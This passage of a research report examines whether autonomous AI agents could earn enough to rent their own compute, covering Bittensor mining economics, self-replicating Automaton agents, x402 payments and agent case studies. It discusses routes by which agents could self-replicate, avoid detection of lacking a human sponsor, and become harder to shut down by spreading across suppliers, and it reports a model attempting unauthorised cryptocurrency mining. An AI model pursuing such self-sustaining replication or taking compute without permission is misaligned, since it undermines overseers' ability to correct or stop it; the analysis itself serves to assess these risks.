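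Chutes had already begun to cut back. Early customers had received 200 free requests a day for almost a year, but in February Chutes' *Community Announcement* (2026) described the offer as "no longer sustainable". Chutes removed models protected by confidential computing from the offer on 27 February and set 15 March as the end date for the rest. An agent that relies on free or heavily discounted inference could lose access to it at short notice.

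### Could an agent pay its rent this way?

Chutes pays miners according to the computing time they provided over the previous seven days. For an agent that rents its GPUs, daily profit is roughly

$$\Pi = \frac{g}{G} \times E \times P - 24gr - K$$

Here $g$ is the number of GPUs the agent rents, $G$ the total number that miners run, $E$ the tokens that miners share each day, $P$ the token price and $r$ the hourly rent per GPU. $K$ covers the extra server, the entry fee and the cost of selling tokens. The formula assumes that every GPU is of the same type and equally busy.

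Suppose the agent rents eight H200s at November's median price of $4.61 an hour each, or $6,196 a week in total. At $10.83 per token, all of Chutes' miners together receive about $32,000 a day. That would pay the rent on 289 H200s, so the agent loses money if the whole fleet is larger. The table shows the agent's weekly result before $K$.

| H200s in the whole fleet | Token at $15.79 (mid-2026) | Token at $10.83 (26 November) |
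|---|---|---|
| 200 | +$6,856 | +$2,756 |
| 400 | +$330 | −$1,720 |
| 800 | −$2,933 | −$3,958 |

With 400 H200s in the fleet, the agent could just about cover its rent in mid-2026, but by late November its losses would exceed a quarter of the rent.

Competition makes a lasting profit unlikely. As with Pearl mining, profits attract more miners until those who rent GPUs by the hour lose money, while those who own their hardware or have long contracts can continue. An agent could do better by finding unusually cheap GPUs or keeping them busier than its rivals.

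Because Chutes counts computing time over seven days, a new miner earns only about half its eventual rate during the first week. The agent would also need several thousand dollars for rent before its income caught up. An agent that had been earning $200 a week from a blog could not afford this.

Even a profitable miner can't use its GPUs for itself while they serve Chutes' customers, so its mining profit would have to cover its own inference and the other costs in the break-even condition.

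No one appears to have documented an AI agent completing this loop without human help. A program supplied by Chutes already does much of the daily work by choosing which models to run and when to start or stop them. The remaining tasks include acquiring suitable servers, setting them up, repairing faults and keeping enough cash for weeks when income falls short. Bittensor's open registration doesn't make servers easier to acquire, because a supplier of whole machines may still want to know who the customer is.

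### Getting a place and keeping it

Bittensor's *Mining* guide describes an entry fee that, by default, rises by 26% with each new registration and halves about every 72 minutes. Ten registrations in quick succession would multiply it by about ten. The default limits are 0.0005 TAO and 100 TAO, or about 11 cents and $21,200 at August's price. Miners don't get the fee back if they lose their place. A July draft of the guide also describes subnets that require miners to lock up collateral, which they keep if they are evicted.

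When a subnet is full, each newcomer replaces the participant who earns least. New miners are protected from replacement for 13.7 hours by default, and for longer on many subnets. A miner can earn nothing for part of that time, because validators may take a while to notice it. Validators also build up a financial interest in miners they have supported for a long time, so at first a newcomer earns less than an identical established miner.

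If 192 miners shared Chutes' November rewards equally, each would get about $167 a day, enough to rent one and a half H200s. An agent renting one full server would need more than five times that share to cover the rent. Miners with many machines can earn that much, but if there were more than about 36 such servers in total, miners renting them at the median price would lose money.

Miners also have to prove that their hardware is real. Chutes' test makes a GPU multiply matrices generated from details of the device, and at least 95% of the card's memory must be free. Chutes explains that its software can later request a random piece of the model's weights to confirm that a miner is running the right model. Miners who fail such checks are removed. These tests make it much harder to collect rewards with fake GPUs, as people did on io.net.

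They don't identify the miner. Chutes designed its security for miners who are "anonymous and permissionless". But its default settings send all miners to one validator, at Chutes' own web address. The company behind that validator assigns and measures the work, so it could still cut off an anonymous miner's income.

### Who earns the rewards

The most detailed study of Bittensor's rewards covers the period before subnets had their own tokens. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake, enough to control the scores if they cooperated.

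Miners' rewards correlated at 0.5 to 0.8 with stake but only 0.1 to 0.3 with performance. Lui and Sun conclude that stake drives earnings far more than quality does. However, miners receive their rewards as stake, so successful miners would accumulate more of it even if stake had no effect on their pay. The performance measure also relied on validators' own assessments, not an independent test. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which DefiLlama lists as similar to Chutes, so they may have an interest in criticising Bittensor.

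Validators can get paid without testing any miners by copying each other's scores, because the network rewards them for agreeing. Lui and Sun propose paying validators more for the quality of their assessments.

Subnet owners have also responded to the rules. From November 2025 to June 2026, a subnet received more TAO if investors put more money into its token than they took out. Owners could improve that balance by buying their own tokens or by withholding miners' pay, since miners tend to sell the tokens they earn. Gaspar reports that on 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets withheld at least 99% of miners' pay and only 20 withheld none. An agent that joined one of those 67 subnets would have earned almost nothing, however good its work.

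Bittensor changed its rules in June. It now divides TAO among subnets by token price and reduces the share of any subnet that withholds miners' pay, according to Bittensor's *Emission* documentation. Withholding half of the pay halves a subnet's weight in this division. This should make paying miners nothing less profitable, though the rules still reward a high token price rather than good service as such.

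Supporters argue that open entry lets any competent operator earn money, regardless of location or identity, and that generous rewards attract the best of them. Some of Lui and Sun's data support this. Miners' rewards were spread much more evenly than validators', and concentration was lower on larger and older subnets.

Bittensor's best-known technical success also relied on open entry. The AI lab Covenant trained a 72-billion-parameter model on a Bittensor subnet without a list of approved participants, but few could afford the equipment. About 20 participants did the work, with eight B200s each, according to Clark (2026) in *ImportAI 449*. Eight B200s cost about $12,000 a week at Ornn's price in early December.

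The rewards can lose value quickly. In April 2026, Covenant left Bittensor and sold its subnet tokens, some of which fell by as much as 40% almost immediately. TAO fell by 24% within hours. Covenant accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of having too much control over the network, which Steeves disputed. Ordinary market swings can hurt miners too. TAO lost 10.9% in a day in mid-November, which *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) attributes to a wider fall in cryptocurrency prices.

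An agent could benefit from Bittensor more easily as a customer than as a miner. At Chutes' August prices, an agent that used DeepSeek V4 Flash to read 10 million tokens and write a million each day would pay about $40 a week. People who bought the subnet's crypto tokens would in effect pay part of the agent's bill. Chutes could close the agent's account, but it would have less chance than most inference sellers to notice that a customer had no human sponsor, because it runs its models on encrypted hardware and promises that nobody reads customers' requests.

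## Automaton and other agents that pay for their own servers

Automaton is the best-known attempt to build a self-sustaining agent. The developer Sigil Wen released it as open-source software on 18 February 2026 and promoted it as an AI that could earn its own existence. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* points out that agents could already hold wallets, make x402 payments and wake themselves at set intervals to look for work. Wen combined these features with a rule that the agent stops when its money runs out.

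### How an automaton runs

A person still has to start each agent. According to Conway Research's *Automaton* documentation, that person installs the program, names the agent, writes its first instruction and can put money in its wallet. The program creates the wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway Cloud, a service from Wen's project that sells servers, domain names and inference for stablecoins. From then on, the agent repeatedly reads its instructions and balance, chooses an action, carries it out and checks the result.

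An automaton uses a frontier model while it has enough money. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. When it is nearly out of money, it looks for any source of income, and it stops running if its balance reaches zero.

A successful automaton can copy itself by renting another server, funding the copy's wallet and writing the copy's first instruction. It can also edit most of its own code, but not the three rules that forbid harm, scams and deception. The ban on harm takes priority over staying in operation, and the agent's creator can inspect every change. These safeguards apply to Wen's version, but anyone can download the code and remove them.

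The person who starts an agent might hope to profit from it. Qu and colleagues describe a design in which each copy of the agent pays its own costs from a private wallet and passes part of any surplus to a wallet shared with the developer.

### Registrations, funding and profits

Automaton had more than 18,000 registered agents within days of its launch, as Nancy (2026) reports in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment*. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen claimed that thousands were running. Neither figure shows how many agents had money or did paid work.

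Automatons register under ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities on a blockchain, but registration doesn't reliably show that an agent is active. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* classifies about 95% of roughly 34,000 registered identities as inactive. About 61% came from batch registrations.

Payment records give a rough idea of how many automatons were still active by summer. Automatons use Base, a blockchain that Coinbase set up. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 16,892 buyers of any kind that paid through x402 on Base in the 30 days to early August, so at most that many automatons were still paying that way. The actual number paying was probably far lower, because x402 has many other users, but the count misses agents that were running on credit they had bought earlier.

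Wen paid for part of the early growth. He told TBPN that he loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. So the rush partly reflected demand for servers that someone else was paying for. Speculators also launched a token called CONWAY, which briefly reached a market value of more than $11 million. Its promoters claimed that some of the trading fees went to Wen, which would give him an income even if no agent earned money.

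Nobody appears to have published how many automatons covered their costs or how many still run. Wen was vague about which strategies made money. He argued that agents with a profitable method on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had no more reason than a human trader to reveal it. He also expects most agents to fail and a few to do very well. If he is right, a handful of poor results can't rule out success elsewhere, and a profitable agent could pay for copies of itself. But profits that are kept secret can't be verified, and there seems to be no documented case of a profitable automaton.

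Results for individual agents are less encouraging. vmxd's *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real* describes a user who ran an agent for 14 days. The article doesn't name the software but repeats Automaton's slogan almost word for word. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on inference and earned nothing. It wrote sales proposals that nobody had requested and compiled lists of possible customers, but it never found a customer. Inference cost about 14 cents per goal, and earning about $20 a week would have covered it.

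An agent called Fortune Cat had $7.61 left after running for more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, according to Tiphis in *Surviving as an AI Agent*. The article, which the agent reportedly wrote, recommends four ways to earn money and asks readers for tips, but gives no income figure. Fortune Cat had also started 371 worker agents, about 1.6 an hour, but all of them had stopped and none had become self-sustaining. They were meant to be short-lived, though some stopped early because of network faults or too little funding.

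### One founder's servers

Wen announced in the documentation that he had bought more physical servers for Conway Cloud. He could therefore stop every automaton there by switching off the machines or closing the service, however much money the agents had in their wallets. A creditor or a court would also have only one operator to deal with. As of February, Wen had not announced a company or outside funding for the project, so its servers depended heavily on one person's finances.

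Conway Cloud also relied on other companies for its best models. It offered Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, whose weights are private, alongside the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could have refused to supply a reseller whose customers were unsupervised agents. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticised the project on similar grounds, arguing that agents can't be truly self-sovereign while they depend on such companies. His larger worry was that the project lengthened the feedback loop between humans and AI, which would make it harder for people to notice and correct mistakes.

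A person can also run the program on another computer, but can then switch it off. Wen's design puts the account, the server and the inference in one place, which makes renting simpler for software but also makes the agent easier to shut down. An agent that leased machines from several Akash suppliers would be harder to stop than one on Conway Cloud.

### Other agents with public accounts

The fullest accounts of an agent's finances come from a blog by an agent known as Sami. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife) describes a budget of $30 a day for inference. The agent's only income was a $50 contract to build a bot, in its second week, which would pay for 40 hours of its 79 days.

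Sami had trouble reaching customers. The publishing sites dev.to and Zenn closed its accounts without giving a reason. It won none of the jobs it bid on at a marketplace for agents, and a listing on another site brought no work. By about day 40, it had no source of income. The post ends by asking readers to buy a $5 collection of essays, so the agent had something to gain from describing its losses. However, its figures are more specific than those in most such reports.

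A news item about what appears to be the same agent makes it sound much more successful. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that a Japanese research project gave six agents $600 each and that only Sami was still running after five months. The item relies on one thread on X. If Sami started with $600, the money would have run out after 20 days at $30 a day. The first 79 days cost $1,720 more than the grant and the $50 contract combined, so someone must have kept paying.

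A more recent agent, called Sarah Kelly, did find a paying customer. In September 2026, it emailed the podcast host Conor Bronsdon and offered to write an article about what it costs to be an agent. Bronsdon paid $5 for the article and $3 for an addition, as he describes in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (2026). The agent runs on iLands, a platform that suspends agents with no credit and wakes them when they get more. By the agent's account, a day costs between a few hundred and a few thousand credits, at about 1,000 credits to the dollar. The $8 would have lasted 16 days at 500 credits a day, or less than three days at 3,000.

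The agent's earlier income had come from gifts and from work commissioned on iLands itself. Bronsdon paid by card through a link, so the agent didn't need a customer with cryptocurrency, but it did need iLands to turn the payment into credit. Bronsdon had become curious about such agents after a post about one of them got more than a million views. People may buy the first few articles about being an AI agent out of that curiosity, but they probably won't buy thousands.

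Another platform, build or die, lets users deposit money for an agent to spend. Its page *The Graveyard* listed 66 stopped agents in May 2026. Of the 20 on the first page, six are labeled "budget exhausted" and five "user killed". The other nine, all from February and March, have no label. One agent ran for more than 900 cycles without anyone using its service, and another received five requests, all free. The list leaves out agents that were still running, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate. The "user killed" labels do show that at least five of the agents still had a sponsor who could end them.

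In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs ran a more controlled test of whether an AI agent could earn money. In Project Vend, Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in its first month, partly because Claude sold some goods below cost and gave in to requests for discounts. In December, Anthropic reported that newer models were running the shop mostly at a profit. Stronger models evidently helped, but people stocked the shelves and the shop had a ready supply of customers, which Sami lacked.

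Other experiments have focused on spending. Alby, a company that makes bitcoin payment software, reported in February 2026 that an agent had bought a server and model credits with bitcoin. The report is evidence that software can make such purchases, although Alby has an interest in promoting them. It doesn't show that the agent could pay for its next server.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) tests a similar idea for file-sharing servers. A person starts the first server, and each later one inherits economic settings that determine how it spends bitcoin on further servers. The experiment ran the real software against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the VPS market. Replicas can reveal faults before real money is at stake, but they can't show whether real customers would pay enough to keep the servers running.

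### What x402 automates

x402 is a payment protocol built on the web's long-unused error code 402, "Payment Required". When an agent requests something from a website, the website replies with this code and a price. The agent signs a permission to transfer that amount in stablecoins. A company called a facilitator sends the permission to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee, and the website then delivers what the agent requested.

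This makes very small sales practical. Jin and colleagues found that the average payment was 5.5 cents. They cite the payment company Stripe's standard American card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which would make the fee on such a sale more than five times its price. An agent that pays for each request also has little prepaid money to lose if a seller cuts it off.

Paying this way doesn't reduce the model seller's control over price and access, and the stablecoin issuer can still freeze the agent's balance.

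The software is also immature. Jin and colleagues examined 377 problems reported in projects that connect agents to blockchains and found that 31% involved missing security controls. One program wrote its access credentials to an ordinary log. A similar mistake with a wallet key could cost an agent all its money. In another project, the server rejected a payment that the buyer had properly authorised. Some sellers delivered work without getting paid.

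### How much x402 trade is real

x402's payment counts look like strong evidence of an economy run by agents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. But facilitators cover the transaction fees, so anyone can generate millions of payments between wallets they control at almost no cost. The facilitators' fees for the whole count came to only about $356,000.

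To separate real trade from such payments, Ling and colleagues checked whether the money left the group of wallets it came from. They linked wallets that shared an unusual funding source or had addresses with a matching pattern, then sorted payments into three categories.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or all the money stays in a closed loop | 21% | 54% |
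| Internal: payer and seller belong to the same linked group | 64% | 17% |
| Unattributed: the money goes outside any known group | 15% | 29% |

Three wallets made about 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, and stopped within two seconds of each other in November 2025. In another group, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to one seller, which returned 98% of the money to the group's original funder.

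An internal payment may be real. A company that manages wallets for many customers' agents may fund them all from one account, which would make real purchases look linked. Regular, identical payments are also weak evidence of fake trade, because real agents may buy the same thing at fixed intervals. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for real trade. At most $20.3 million could not be shown to be fake, but only $188,000 of the unattributed money reached a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue.

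Averaged over the 280 days, the range is $671 to about $72,000 a day. At November's median price for eight B300s, the lower figure would cover less than half the cost of running one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the upper figure would pay for about 40 copies. The true amount may be well above the minimum, since the catalogue doesn't include every real seller.

Trade seems to have shrunk since then. The payments Jin and colleagues counted up to early August were worth about $21,300 a day, 86% less than the earlier average, but the number of payments per day was only about 20% lower. The two studies used different lists of facilitators, so the comparison is approximate. Jin and colleagues describe an active market of frequent small purchases, but they didn't screen out payments between linked wallets.

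Selling through x402 would give most agents very little income. The catalogue advertised 25,163 services on Base, but they shared only 811 payment addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and only 97 had earned at least $100. Half of the 624 had earned less than $4 in total, which wouldn't cover a month of the cheapest VPS.

### Income ran short before servers did

The table gives the first constraint that each agent met. "Outside income" means money from customers, not from the agent's sponsor or platform.

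| Agent | Time running | Cost | Outside income | First constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent described by vmxd | 14 days | $39.26 for inference | $0 | Income |
| Fortune Cat | Over 230 hours | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| Sami | 79 days | About $2,370 | $50 | Income |
| Sarah Kelly | Unknown | Up to a few dollars a day | $8 | Income |
| Stopped agents on build or die | 5 to 950 cycles | Varies | Little or none reported | Income, or a user's decision |

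Conway Cloud's first days are a partial exception, because agents used up server credits faster than Wen could pay for them. The shortage arose because Wen was paying for the servers with his own money, not because the agents earned more from customers than they could spend.

Identity and reputation still mattered, but mainly when the agents tried to sell their work. A client has to trust a contractor to do good work, and a publishing site has to protect its readers from spam. Sami could keep running after two sites closed its accounts, but it could no longer earn money there.

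Better models should make agents more competent at paid work. Most of these trials used models from early 2026, so they are a poor guide to what agents using the strongest models could earn now. But customers can buy the same models, so if an agent charges much more than its inference costs, a client may prefer to run their own. A self-sustaining agent would need something extra, such as a good reputation, an audience or a trading method that others lack.

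An agent that doesn't earn enough to rent computing power might take it without permission. A research team affiliated with Alibaba has reported that a model attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training.

None of these public accounts shows whether an agent with plenty of money could rent the hardware for a large model. The agents bought inference and needed only small servers, and they ran out of money long before a shortage of large GPU servers could affect them.
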